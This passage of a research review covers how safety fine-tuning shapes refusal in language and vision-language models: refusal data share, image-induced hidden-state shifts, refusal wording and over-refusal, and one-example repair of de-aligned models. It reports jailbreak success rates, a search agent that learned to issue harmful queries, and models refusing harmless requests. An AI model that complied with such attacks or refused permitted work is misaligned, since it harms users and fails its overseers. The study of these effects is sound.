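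After fine-tuning on 7,000 examples, of which 2,000 (28.57%) were refusals, LLaVA-v1.5-7B had an attack success rate of 5.60%. Its accuracy on the image questions in ScienceQA, a set of school science problems, fell from 70.12% to 68.02%. Wang and colleagues compare these results with what they would expect from a model that refused 28.57% of requests regardless of content. Its attack success rate would be about 70%, and its accuracy on ordinary picture questions would drop by 15% to 20%. They infer that the fine-tuned model could already recognize harmful requests and needed only enough refusal examples to start refusing them.

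The 70% figure assumes that the model refuses or answers at random, in proportion to the probabilities. In many tests, the model instead always chooses the most likely next word. It would then never refuse if its chance of refusing were 28.57%, but would refuse every harmful request if its chance of refusing those were 60%. The results therefore show that the model treats attacks differently from ordinary questions, but the difference in its underlying probabilities could be fairly small.

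Another difficulty is that the refused examples were all about medical images and the answered ones mostly weren't, so the model could reduce its loss by learning to refuse questions about medical images. If it had learned only that, nearly all the attacks would still have worked. But it might have learned a broader rule, such as refusing whenever a picture looks unlike its ordinary training data. FigStep's images of printed text and MM-SafetyBench's captioned pictures may well look unlike that data.

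In an experiment reported in their supplement, Wang and colleagues attached the 2,000 stock refusals to questions from LLaVA's ordinary training data, so nothing about the topic or style separated refused questions from answered ones. Attack success fell to 16.85% on MM-SafetyBench and 1.0% on FigStep. Accuracy dropped from 70.12% to 55.20% on ScienceQA but hardly changed on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs.

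Wang and colleagues present this mainly as a reason not to build refusals from ordinary data. It is arguably better evidence for their inference than the medical test, since the model had no topic to rely on and still refused the attacks much more often than the science questions. The experiment didn't include harmless requests in the same format as the attacks, such as a printed list titled "steps to bake bread". If the model refused those too, its refusals would depend on the format as well as on the harm.

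### Where harmless prompts fall short

The medical refusals helped much less with text-only requests. They raised LLaVA-v1.5-7B's refusal rate on XSTest's harmful questions from 75.5% to 82.0%, while VLGuard raised it to 96.5%. VLGuard also made the model refuse more harmless questions, so part of its advantage could be greater general caution. But VLGuard's harmful prompts clearly improved the Mistral-based model's ability to tell harmful questions from harmless ones. VLGuard raised that model's refusals of harmful questions by 31 percentage points and lowered its answers to harmless ones by only 7.2. With medical refusals, the changes were 7 and 3.6 points. Wang and colleagues accept that changing the share of refusals "without incorporating additional knowledge" is unlikely to help much with text.

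Training on the medical refusals also made the models refuse some harmless questions outside the medical data. Before this training, the 7B and 13B LLaVA models answered all 1,000 questions from MMInstruct, a general collection of questions about pictures. Afterwards they answered 88.4% and 85.9%, compared with about 99% after training on VLGuard. Wang and colleagues suggest that the medical data contain many requests to describe an image, so the models learned to refuse similar requests in other data. The models still answered at least 99.8% of questions from LLaVA's own training data.

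The scoring method makes the safety gain harder to interpret. According to Wang and colleagues' supplement, string matching counted 96.37% of the original LLaVA-v1.5-7B's replies to MM-SafetyBench as successful attacks, but the classifier Llama Guard 3 counted only 33.92%. The gap comes from scenarios such as health, legal and financial advice. A model that falls to 5.60% by string matching has therefore stopped answering many requests that the classifier would have allowed. In one example, a user shows a picture of symptoms and asks for the cause. After the medical training, the 7B model refuses, with the explanation that answering would violate "ethical and professional boundaries". It may only be refusing medical questions as it was trained to, with an ethical-sounding reason added. A fluent reason is therefore weak evidence that the model refused because it recognised harm.

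The most important limit is that attacks still often succeeded when refusals were a small share of the training data. Wang and colleagues mixed medical refusals into LLaVA's full instruction tuning data, which has about 665,000 examples. When they added refusals equal to 2% of that data, or about 13,000, the attack success rate was 58.93% on MM-SafetyBench and 99.4% on FigStep. At 5%, the rates were 60.12% and 99.8%. They conclude that refusals without safety knowledge need to make up a large part of the data.

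In the same situation, VLGuard's roughly 2,000 refusals of harmful requests worked much better than 13,000 refusals of medical questions. When Zong and colleagues added VLGuard to LLaVA's instruction data, it made up only 0.3% of the data, and attack success on FigStep fell to 0%. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also reports mixing VLGuard into LLaVA's training data, with attack success rates of 0% on FigStep and 0.4% on MM-SafetyBench.

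A likely reason is that a model can fit a small number of medical refusals by learning to refuse only medical questions. For VLGuard, the equally narrow rule is to refuse harmful requests, which is what developers want. If so, the model learns from harmful prompts when to refuse, even if it could already recognise harm. The refusal-tendency account fits this only if we add that the readiness to refuse may stay tied to the kind of prompt in the data. It spreads to other kinds of prompt only when refusals make up a large share of the data.

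Finally, these models were built on chat models that already refused harmful requests in text. Vicuna, for example, answered only 3.28% of AdvBench's harmful instructions before an image encoder was added. So the experiments can't show that harmless prompts would be enough for a model that had never learned to refuse.

### Why pictures weaken refusals

Wang and colleagues attribute their results to compliance bias, here a tendency to answer any request that comes with a picture. They think the model can still make moral judgements after visual instruction tuning but no longer acts on them.

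Liu, Shang and colleagues give a different explanation in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, based on hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each token at each layer. The language model's safety training covered only the hidden states that text produces. Adding a picture moves the hidden states outside that region, so the refusals don't carry over.

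Liu and colleagues tested LLaVA-v1.5-7B on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 malicious questions, each paired with a harmless picture that isn't needed to understand the question. The model gave unsafe replies to 61.53% of the questions when the pictures were included and 1.91% when they were left out. With a blank image instead, the rate was still 56.87%, so the content of the pictures had little effect. When they plotted the model's hidden states, inputs with and without images formed clearly separate groups.

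They then tried to undo the shift while the model was running, without any training. Let h_o be the hidden state for a question with its picture, h_t the state for the question alone, and h_c the state for the question with a meaningless image. The corrected state is

h* = h_o + α(h_t − h_c)

As an invented example, suppose each state has two numbers, with h_t = (2, 1), h_c = (5, 1) and h_o = (5.5, 2). Going from h_t to h_c adds 3 to the first number, which is the effect of having any image at all. With α = 1, the correction subtracts this 3 from h_o and gives (2.5, 2), which keeps what this particular picture contributed. In the real model, the correction reduced unsafe replies on VLSafe from 61.53% to 3.15%, while accuracy on ScienceQA fell only from 68.03% to 66.14%.

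This is impressive for a method with no training examples, but it doesn't rule out compliance bias. If visual training has taught the model to comply whenever there is an image, a blank image will trigger that tendency too. The tendency would then be part of the difference between h_c and h_t, so the correction would remove it along with everything else that an image changes. Both explanations predict that training the model to refuse harmless picture questions will help, since it teaches the model to refuse in the region where picture inputs lie.

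Compliance bias and the shift an image causes in the hidden states differ more in what they predict for text-only requests after visual training. Lee and colleagues trained the safety-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on LLaVA's data after filtering out unsafe text and pictures. Its attack success rate on text-only tests rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, while its refusal rate on XSTest's harmless questions fell from 68% to 19.6%. The model had become more compliant in general, as compliance bias would predict. A shift caused by an image can't explain this, because the requests contained no images.

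The result is also hard to reconcile with the claim by Wang and colleagues that safety is "not lost but rather obscured". Lee and colleagues found large weight changes in layers that earlier work had linked to safety, and describe the damage as an erosion of safety knowledge. Most of the rise in attack success came from WildJailbreak's disguised requests, where it went from 10.9% to 58.1%. On SorryBench, another collection of unsafe requests, it went from 6.5% to 26.2%. The model may have kept its response to obvious harm but lost some of the subtler judgement that disguised requests require.

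Harmless examples in the visual training data seem to cause most of the damage to safety. Zong and colleagues found 247 examples in LLaVA's data that a safety classifier marked as unsafe. Retraining without them reduced unsafe answers on XSTest only from 26.5% to 22.5%, still well above Vicuna's 9.5%. The filtered training by Lee and colleagues also supports this conclusion.

In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (October 2026), Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues made pairs of pictures that differ in one small region, such as a traffic light that is green in one and red in the other. They asked three vision-language models whether the picture and request were safe together, and separately asked a question about the picture, such as whether the light was red. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model wrongly called an unsafe picture safe, it answered the question about the picture correctly.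 The information about the hazard got lost between the image and the text that followed it. Strengthening the model's attention to the relevant parts of the image recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards.

The models could evidently identify the relevant details, but they gave the wrong answer when asked directly about safety, so the problem wasn't just a failure to refuse. For these everyday hazards, the claim that a model "knows" a request is harmful and merely fails to act on it credits the model with too much. Malicious requests like FigStep's may be easier to recognize as harmful, because the printed words make the harm explicit.

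*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies requests to locate something in a picture. Before safety training, the models' hidden states for harmful and harmless requests were closer together in this task than when matching requests were put as ordinary questions. Supervised fine-tuning moved one model's hidden states for harmful requests from 0.08 to 0.49 on a scale towards the region associated with refusal, and those for harmless requests only from 0.04 to 0.11. This fits the idea that an unfamiliar task can hide harm the model would otherwise detect, although the training data here taught the model to refuse harmful requests.

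### Training on replies without any prompts

The vision-language experiments all start from models with some safety training. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, started from base models and removed the prompts altogether. In their method, response tuning, each training example consists of a marker that opens the assistant's turn and then a reply. The loss is

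L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is the usual loss without the prompt x. The model learns what an assistant's replies look like, but its training data omits the instructions they answer. At test time, it receives an instruction as usual.

For the safety test, they took 1,000 ordinary replies from an instruction dataset and added up to 500 refusals from the data of Bianchi and colleagues. They compared the resulting models with ones trained on the same replies together with their prompts. The harmful test requests came from AdvBench, HarmBench, XSTest and a fourth set, MaliciousInstruct. A language model judged whether each reply was a refusal, and it was right on 98% of 120 check examples. These are the average results with ordinary replies from Alpaca, a popular instruction dataset:

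| Base model | Harmful requests refused: replies only, no added refusals | Harmful requests refused: replies only, 500 refusals | Harmful requests refused: with prompts, 500 refusals | Harmless XSTest questions refused: replies only, 500 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 42% | 88% | 92% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 62% | 91% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 49% | 89% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21% | 45% | 90% | 14% |

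Refusals made up a third of the training replies. Gemma 2 9B refused close to a third of the harmless questions and 88% of the harmful requests, although it had never been trained on a harmful request paired with a refusal. It must have connected harmful requests with refusal using what it learned in pretraining. This is good evidence for the refusal-tendency account, and the result doesn't depend on restoring earlier safety training.

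The other three models gained much less. An and colleagues say that refusal rates without prompts "approach" those with prompts, which is accurate for the larger Gemma model but overstates the results for the rest. The results also depended heavily on which ordinary replies were used. With the replies from LIMA, Llama 3.1 8B refused 85% of harmful requests when trained without prompts and 77% when trained with them, but Mistral 7B refused only 41% without prompts and 69% with them. Training with prompts also required fewer refusals. With Alpaca and 100 refusals, Llama 3.1 8B refused 82% of harmful requests when trained with the prompts, more than when it was trained on 500 refusals without them.

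Removing the prompts also leaves some information about harm in the refusals. One mentions "violent or harmful actions towards animals", and another mentions instructions for committing a crime. A model trained on these learns that refusals tend to mention violence and crime. When a test request mentions violence, the model becomes more likely to reply about violence, and most such replies in the training data are refusals. An experiment could rule this out only with refusals that give no reasons, and Kim and Kim's split between refusal statement and rationale could be used to make them. The stock refusals in the medical test give no reasons, but the models there had already had safety training.

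An and colleagues got a similar result without any training. They gave base models a prompt containing three ordinary replies and one refusal, but not the requests those replies answered. The models handled safety questions about as well as when the requests were included. However, the prompt also contained an explicit instruction not to write harmful or illegal content, so the result can't be attributed to the examples alone.

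### A safety penalty on harmless searches

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach chat models to use a search engine, rewarding correct answers to harmless factual questions. The training still weakened the models' safety. When a user made a harmful request and told the model to begin its reply with a search, the trained models were more likely to search for exactly what the request asked for, and then to follow up with more detailed searches. Before this training, the models more often searched for something safer, such as the legal consequences of money laundering.

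To prevent this, Yang and colleagues found a direction in the hidden states that separates harmful searches from safe ones, and penalised the model for moving along it. The reward became

r = r_task − λ · max(0, ĥ · d̂)

where r_task is the reward for the answer, ĥ is the hidden state at the start of a search, d̂ is the harmful direction, both scaled to length 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Most harmless searches have a negative product ĥ · d̂ and receive no penalty. About 10% of the Qwen model's harmless searches fell slightly on the harmful side, with an average product of about 0.04. At λ = 16, such a search costs the model about 0.64 points of reward. This was enough to change its behaviour, and by step 50 of training fewer than 1% of harmless searches incurred a penalty.

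Training on harmless questions alone worked as well as training with 8,000 harmful examples added. Training on only the harmful examples failed, even with 32,000 of them. With no reward for correct answers, the model stopped searching or sent only the word "query" to the search engine.

Yang and colleagues still used 600 harmful instructions to find the direction before training began. These defined what counted as a harmful search, and training on harmless questions was then enough to steer the model away from it. Collecting 600 prompts without written replies takes much less work than curating thousands of pairs, but the result is weaker evidence that a model can learn to be safe from harmless data alone.

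The penalty also only made the models about as safe as they had been before search training. When a user forced an early search, the Qwen model's searches scored 39.7 out of 100 for safety with the penalty, compared with 37.0 for the original chat model. For the Llama model, the scores were 24.8 and 22.5. Many of the searches were still harmful, as they had been in the original chat models.

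## Experiments that change the wording of the refusals

Kim and Kim trained base models, which had no earlier safety training, whereas the models that Wang and colleagues trained on a stock refusal had already had some. Kim and Kim used the same harmful prompts in every training set and changed only the replies. The wording of the replies hardly affected how often the models refused plainly harmful requests, but it greatly affected how often they refused harmless ones.

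### Same prompts, different replies

Kim and Kim illustrate the problem with two questions, "How do I blow up a house?" and "How do I blow up a balloon?" Llama 3.1 8B, trained on refusals that start with an apology, declined both. It apologised, said it could not explain anything potentially harmful, and advised caution when handling balloons. After training on the same refusals without the apology, it still declined to help with the house but explained how to inflate the balloon.

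The experiments used four base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each training set combined 1,024 ordinary examples from Alpaca with 256 harmful prompts from Bianchi and colleagues' data. A larger Llama model first rewrote each safe reply as a refusal statement followed by at least two sentences of rationale, then produced the variants. Refusals made up 20% of every training set, so their share can't explain any difference between the results.

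The table shows the variants, with short invented replies to the house question, and the percentage of test prompts that Llama answered.

| Condition | A training reply of this kind | Harmful prompts answered: AdvBench / MaliciousInstruct | Harmless prompts answered: XSTest / OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and rationale | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. Destroying a building is illegal. It can also kill people. | 2% / 2% | 39% / 41% |
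| Statement in the middle | Destroying a building is illegal. I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. It can also kill people. | 3% / 3% | 58% / 52% |
| Statement at the end | Destroying a building is illegal. It can also kill people. I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. | 2% / 4% | 60% / 54% |
| Statement only | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. | 3% / 2% | 48% / 44% |
| Rationale only | Destroying a building is illegal. It can also kill people. | 2% / 6% | 71% / 60% |
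| Generic rationale | This kind of action is illegal. It can also kill people. | 3% / 2% | 66% / 60% |
| Request-specific rationale | Blowing up a house is illegal. It can also kill people. | 4% / 5% | 80% / 72% |

### Refusing harmful requests

Llama answered only 2% to 6% of the harmful prompts in every condition. It learned to refuse them without being given reasons, which counts against the knowledge account, and without the apology, which counts against a simple version of the style account. The results best fit the refusal-tendency account, in which the model learns from the examples not to answer requests like these, and either kind of wording is enough to teach it this.

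The other two accounts remain possible. Rationales have a recognisable style too, and many begin with a phrase such as "Engaging in". The harmful prompts also stayed in every training set, so the model could have learned something about harm from them.

Leaving out the apology may make a model slightly less safe. Mistral answered 1% of AdvBench prompts and 0% of MaliciousInstruct prompts after training on statements with rationales, but 6% and 8% after training on request-specific rationales without the apology. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the figures for request-specific rationales were 5% and 1%, so much of the apparent loss of safety depends on the judge.

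Rationales made more difference on harder tests. Kim and Kim averaged the share of harmful requests that each model answered on HarmBench, JailbreakBench, WildJailbreak and SORRY-Bench. After training on statements alone, rationales alone and both together, the averages were 25%, 20% and 21% for Llama; 27%, 15% and 16% for Mistral; and 16%, 13% and 14% for Gemma. Qwen's barely differed, at 15%, 15% and 16%. The largest gap on any one test was on WildJailbreak, where Mistral answered 33% of requests after training on statements alone and 16% after rationales alone.

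The claim that reasons add nothing therefore holds for plain harmful requests but is too strong for these tests. The models trained on rationales may not have learned more about harm, though, because length could explain some of their advantage against jailbreaks. The rationales averaged 361 characters and the statements 89, so each harmful prompt came with about four times as much text to learn from. Kim and Kim tested short rationales only on the plain harmful requests and the harmless look-alikes.

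### Answering harmless look-alikes

Llama answered 39% of XSTest's harmless questions after training on statements followed by rationales, and 80% after training on request-specific rationales alone. The other three models showed much the same pattern, answering 72% to 83% after training on request-specific rationales, 65% to 75% with the original rationales, and 31% to 56% when the training replies opened with a statement. The pattern also held for larger models. Llama 3.1 70B answered 75% after training on rationales alone, 38% after training on statements alone, and 50% after training on both.

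Length doesn't explain the difference here. Kim and Kim cut each rationale to its first sentence, which reduced the average length to 98 characters. Llama trained on these shortened rationales answered 74% of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with 48% when trained on statements of similar length. Telling the models at test time to think step by step didn't close the gap either.

The scoring probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. On harmless prompts, the judge counted any reply containing an apology, disclaimer or ethical warning as a refusal, even if it answered the question. For example, one reply to "How do I shoot a goal in football?" apologises that a language model has no physical abilities, then gives shooting tips, and the judge's instructions class it as a refusal. Kim and Kim adopted this strict rule because it agreed better with human graders, but they checked this only on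 the replies of the rationale-only Llama model. Under the more lenient rule they used for harmful prompts, that model's XSTest score would have been 81% instead of 71%. The models trained on statements could gain even more, since they have learned to apologise.

*Think Before Refusal*, an earlier study, reports a similar effect in 15 base models with between 2 and 70 billion parameters. The models were trained on 1,800 ordinary examples and 200 harmful prompts, with the reason for refusing placed before a standard refusal. With reasons written by GPT-4, Llama 2 70B answered 96% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 64% when trained on the refusal alone. It still answered at most 1% of harmful prompts.

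In another version of that experiment, each base model wrote the reasons for its own training data. These reasons also reduced over-refusal, though less than GPT-4's did. A model can hardly gain new knowledge of harm from text it wrote itself, so at least some of the benefit must come from learning to consider the request before replying.

### Why a fixed opening causes over-refusal

The training loss may explain why the order matters. If every safe reply starts with "I'm sorry", the model can predict the first word once it has grouped the prompt with the harmful ones, and a shortcut such as the word "kill" can be enough for that. The reasons come too late to affect this choice, which would explain why adding them after the statement didn't reduce Llama's over-refusal. If the reply instead begins "Counterfeiting money is illegal", the model has to use more of the prompt to predict the opening.

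Kim and Kim tested this explanation in three ways. They first put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale. The greeting has nothing to do with safety, but it reduced the share of harmless XSTest questions that Llama answered from 71% to 44%. For the other three models, the share fell by 11 to 20 percentage points. When a user asked how to fix a cracked pipe, the model trained with the greeting thanked them and recommended a plumber, while the model trained without it explained how to use epoxy putty. The strict scoring rule can't explain this result, since the greeting is neither an apology nor a warning. The result is good evidence that a fixed opening can become a signal for caution whatever its words mean.

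They then replaced the usual apology with 15 differently worded statements. This raised the share of harmless questions that Llama answered from 39% to 55%, still well below the 71% for rationales alone. Mistral improved from 49% to 63%, but the share of AdvBench prompts it answered also rose, from 1% to 10%. Gemma stayed at 44%. Varying the wording helps some models, but it isn't a reliable substitute for leaving the statement out.

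In the third test, Kim and Kim tied the refusal statement to one of five keywords: drug, kill, money, steal or shoot. For each keyword, they made a training set in which only the replies to prompts containing that word, about 51 of the 256, opened with a refusal statement. The other replies had only rationales. They then asked each model 50 harmless questions per keyword.

Attaching the statement to "shoot" lowered the share of harmless "shoot" questions that Llama answered from 88% to 72%. When the statement was attached to any of the other words, the share stayed between 88% and 90%. The harmful prompts and rationales were the same throughout, so this is direct evidence that a statement can create a shortcut based on a single word.

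The effect sometimes spread beyond the chosen word. Llama answered 60% of the harmless "money" questions when no refusal statement was used, 42% when the statement was attached to one of the other words, and 36% when it was attached to "money" itself. In Gemma, over-refusal spread more widely across the keywords. Refusal statements seem to make models more cautious in general as well as more sensitive to particular words.

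Kim and Kim also measured how certain each model was about its first word. They used entropy, as Wu and colleagues had for categories of harm, but calculated it with natural logarithms. Entropy is 0 if the model is completely certain and higher if several words are plausible. On AdvBench, Llama's average entropy was 0.04 after training on statements with rationales and 1.11 after training on rationales alone. If a model chose between two words, 0.04 would mean a probability of about 99.3% for one of them. Three equally likely words would give an entropy of about 1.11.

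It is fine for a model to be certain when it refuses a harmful request, and any model trained on a fixed opening probably will be. The results on XSTest's harmless questions are more worrying. Llama wrongly refused most of them when trained with statements, yet its entropy was only 0.25, compared with 0.84 when trained without them. With statements, it usually settled on whether to refuse at the first word, even when it was wrong.

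To find out which words influenced this choice, the researchers blanked out one word of the prompt at a time and measured how much the entropy changed. They then inspected 79 XSTest prompts by hand. After training on rationales alone, the influential words were meaningful parts of the request in 98.7% of cases. After training with statements, they were meaningful in only 8.8% of cases, risky-looking in 60.8%, and uninformative in the rest. In the balloon question, for example, "balloon" carries much of the meaning and "blow up" looks risky.

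This result agrees with the keyword experiment but is weaker evidence. A change in entropy shows that a word affects the model's certainty, but the model may still produce the same opening. The categories also depend on the researchers' judgement.

Newer models are still sensitive to single words. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested eight chat models from the Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2, Gemma 4 and Phi-4 families. They took harmless prompts that a model had refused and replaced one influential word with a synonym that didn't suggest harm. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points. The experiment shows that the problem isn't confined to small experimental models, but not whether refusal statements in the training data caused it.

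### How harmless parts of a prompt become triggers

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that a model can learn to associate refusal with the harmless parts of a harmful prompt, as well as with more obvious cues like the word "kill". They call these harmless cues refusal triggers. One of their examples is the prompt "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" The harm is in the deception, but training the model to refuse this prompt also links refusal to making a video and to the words "can you help me".

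To isolate the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training prompt and keep as much of the rest as possible. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet and retrieving documents legally. The researchers kept only the rewritten prompts that GPT-4o did not refuse.

They then tested a version of Llama 3 8B with little remaining safety training. It initially refused 3.6% of these harmless requests, but refused all of them after safety fine-tuning on harmful prompts alone. When the training data also included ordinary examples, it refused 71%, and this fell to 45% when the researchers reworded the requests to share fewer details with the originals. The model had evidently learned to associate refusal with much of the prompt besides the harm.

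Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain how refusal spreads from one prompt to another. When training makes refusal y more likely for a harmful prompt x, it also changes the probability for another prompt x′, roughly in proportion to how similarly the network treats the two:

ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

Here K compares how small changes in the network's weights affect its outputs for x and x′. In an invented example, a training step on a question about killing a neighbour makes the model 10 percentage points more likely to refuse that question. If K between the neighbour question and "How do I kill a Python process?" is 0.8 times K between the neighbour question and itself, the model becomes about 8 points more likely to refuse the Python question. If the ratio is 0.1 for a request for a pancake recipe, the increase is about 1 point.

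Lu and colleagues estimated K for small samples of prompts during safety fine-tuning. K between harmful prompts and their look-alikes stayed high throughout, and refusals of both kinds of prompt rose together. The researchers attribute the similarity to pretraining, which means that a model distinguishes harmful prompts imprecisely before fine-tuning. This is a problem for the refusal-tendency account if that account assumes the model can already tell exactly which prompts to refuse.

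The explanation also fits Kim and Kim's results. With a fixed opening, every harmful example makes the same first word more likely, and these effects add up on similar prompts. With varied rationales, the examples favour different openings, so the probability of any one opening rises less.

### Matched harmless examples

An obvious remedy is to add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with helpful answers, to the training data. Lu and colleagues added 250 harmless XSTest prompts to a training set of 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. The share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama 3 8B answered rose only from 79% to 84%, even though those prompts were now in its training data. The share it answered on OKTest fell from 89% to 87%.

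Results were better when the network's middle layers were trained to separate harmful prompts from harmless look-alikes before the network was taught to refuse. Llama then answered 92% of the prompts in OKTest, and a judge rated 91% of its replies to harmful prompts safe, down from 93%.

Xue and colleagues matched the harmless examples to the harmful ones instead. They paired their 248 cleaned-up prompts with helpful answers and compared them with about 22,000 generic examples from Alpaca. Both training sets contained the same harmful prompts with refusals. These are the results for the Llama 3 model:

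| Test | Before training | About 22,000 generic examples | 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Hard look-alikes refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Attack success (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Attack success (HEx-PHI) | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

The matched examples clearly worked better, though the model still refused more harmless requests than it had before training. But the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of matching. The model trained with generic examples refused almost every school maths problem, which isn't a normal result of mixing ordinary and safety data. Kim and Kim's Llama model, trained on far fewer ordinary examples, still solved 57% of the same kind of problem.

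Another comparison by Xue and colleagues is more informative because all the harmless examples came from the same source. When they reworded the matched prompts to drop one detail, the model refused 54.6% of everyday requests, up from 21.1%. Dropping more details raised the rate to 60.3%. This supports the idea that harmless examples work best when they closely resemble the harmful ones, although the effect is surprisingly large for such a small change.

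Matching also made the model somewhat less safe. In the table, attack success on SORRY-Bench is 8.0% with matched examples and 1.4% with generic ones. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning, the gap was wider, at 25.3% and 8.2%. This loss of safety may be avoidable. *FalseReject* (2025) reports that training on look-alikes with reasoned answers did not make models easier to jailbreak, and that it made Qwen2.5 7B more resistant to several attacks.

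### How much the data teach about the boundary

Kim and Kim's rationale-only models learned to answer many look-alikes without having matched examples added to their training data. They must have distinguished the balloon from the house largely by using what they had learned in pretraining, as the refusal-tendency account predicts. A fixed opening makes models use this ability less, so the style account is also partly right about over-refusal.

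The best evidence in these experiments for the knowledge account is that request-specific rationales worked better than generic ones. With them, all four models answered more of the harmless XSTest questions, by 12 to 14 percentage points. Naming the harmful action may teach a model which part of a request matters. However, generic rationales often share an opening such as "Engaging in this kind of behavior", while request-specific ones begin in more varied ways, so the advantage could be another effect of wording. Researchers could test this by pairing each prompt with a specific rationale written for a different prompt. If the advantage disappeared, that would show that the content of the rationales matters.

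A model has more to learn from the data when a developer wants a boundary that the model couldn't know from pretraining. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer ordinary political questions. Before this training, the model refused 9.5% of the manipulative requests. A version trained only on refusals of such requests refused 84.8% of them, but it also refused 74% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 2%.

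They also made harmless counterparts to the manipulative prompts, with the same topics but different intentions, and added about 5,000 to the training data. On new pairs of prompts, refusals of the harmless prompt fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful one fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. The test pairs came from a similar generator, so the model may do less well with real users' questions. But it learned to apply a distinction that it didn't apply before training, and it learned much of that distinction from the matched examples.

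## How many safety examples are needed

López-Ávila and colleagues used thousands of examples to teach a model one new distinction. Other researchers report that a few hundred examples, ten, or even one can make a model safe. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments started from different models. Some taught safe behaviour to a base model that had never had any. Others repaired a chat model whose refusals had weakened during later training. A third group worked on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. A model that once refused harmful requests probably needs fewer examples than one that never did, so we can't use a result for one kind of model to decide how many examples another kind needs.

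### Teaching a base model to refuse

Bianchi and colleagues added 100 to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca and trained LLaMA 7B on each mixture. They scored the replies for harmfulness with a small model trained on the 0-to-4 ratings that Anthropic's red-teamers had given their own attacks. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. General ability hardly changed. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was 77.16% without safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000.

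The main drawback was over-refusal. With 2,000 safety examples, the model gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest questions. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that their data had too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They tested only direct requests, not jailbreaks.

Pham and colleagues later varied the number of examples from the same safety data in smaller steps, again with 20,000 Alpaca examples. They say they aim to preserve earlier safety training, but the model they name, Llama 2 7B, is the base version, not the safety-trained chat model. They measured attack success rates on a version of SALAD-Bench, a collection of harmful prompts, that adds known attack methods.

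| Safety examples | Share of training data | Attack success, random choice | Attack success, refusals only, spread over categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 58% | – |
| 50 | 0.2% | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 0.7% | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Most of the improvement came between 50 and 250 examples. Increasing the number from 500 to 1,000 added less than two percentage points, while over-refusal kept rising.

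It is hard to tell whether the number of safety examples matters or their share of the data, because both studies kept the ordinary data at 20,000 examples, so the number and the share rose together. The refusal-tendency account predicts that the share matters most, while the knowledge account predicts that the number of different harmful prompts does. Kim and Kim needed only 256 harmful prompts to make base models refuse nearly all plain harmful requests, but those prompts made up 20% of their data. Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping 250 safety examples and varying the amount of ordinary data.

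The type of example also matters when there are few of them. Pham and colleagues used a classifier to sort the safety data by whether the instruction was harmful and whether the reply refused it, then trained models on 50 examples of one type at a time. Refusals of harmful instructions worked better than either safe, cooperative replies or refusals of harmless instructions. This agrees with the finding that small numbers of medical refusals did little for vision-language models. The sorting was rough, though. One reply classed as a refusal of a harmless instruction responds to a request to research Kentucky's robbery laws, and only explains that robbery is illegal.

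The grammar of the prompts also affected what the model learned. When Bianchi and colleagues trained on Anthropic's original questions instead of their versions reworded as instructions, the model complied more often with harmful instructions. An even mixture of questions and instructions worked about as well as instructions alone. The model's refusals seem to depend on the form of the request as well as its content, because rewording questions as instructions shouldn't matter much if the data taught only a general readiness to refuse, or only what is harmful.

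Pham and colleagues also tried small numbers of examples on other models, including the base and chat versions of Llama 3. With 50 randomly chosen safety examples, the base version scored 2.09 for harmfulness on the scale from 0 to 4, and the chat version scored 1.28. With 100, the scores were 1.80 and 0.83. Part of the gap was probably there before any safety examples, but going from 50 to 100 also lowered the chat version's score more.

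### Repairing a chat model with one example

The most extreme claim about small numbers concerns models that have already had safety training. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, damaged three chat models by training them on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. They then trained each model on a single safe example, repeated for ten epochs (passes through the data). These are the attack success rates:

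| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After one safe example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
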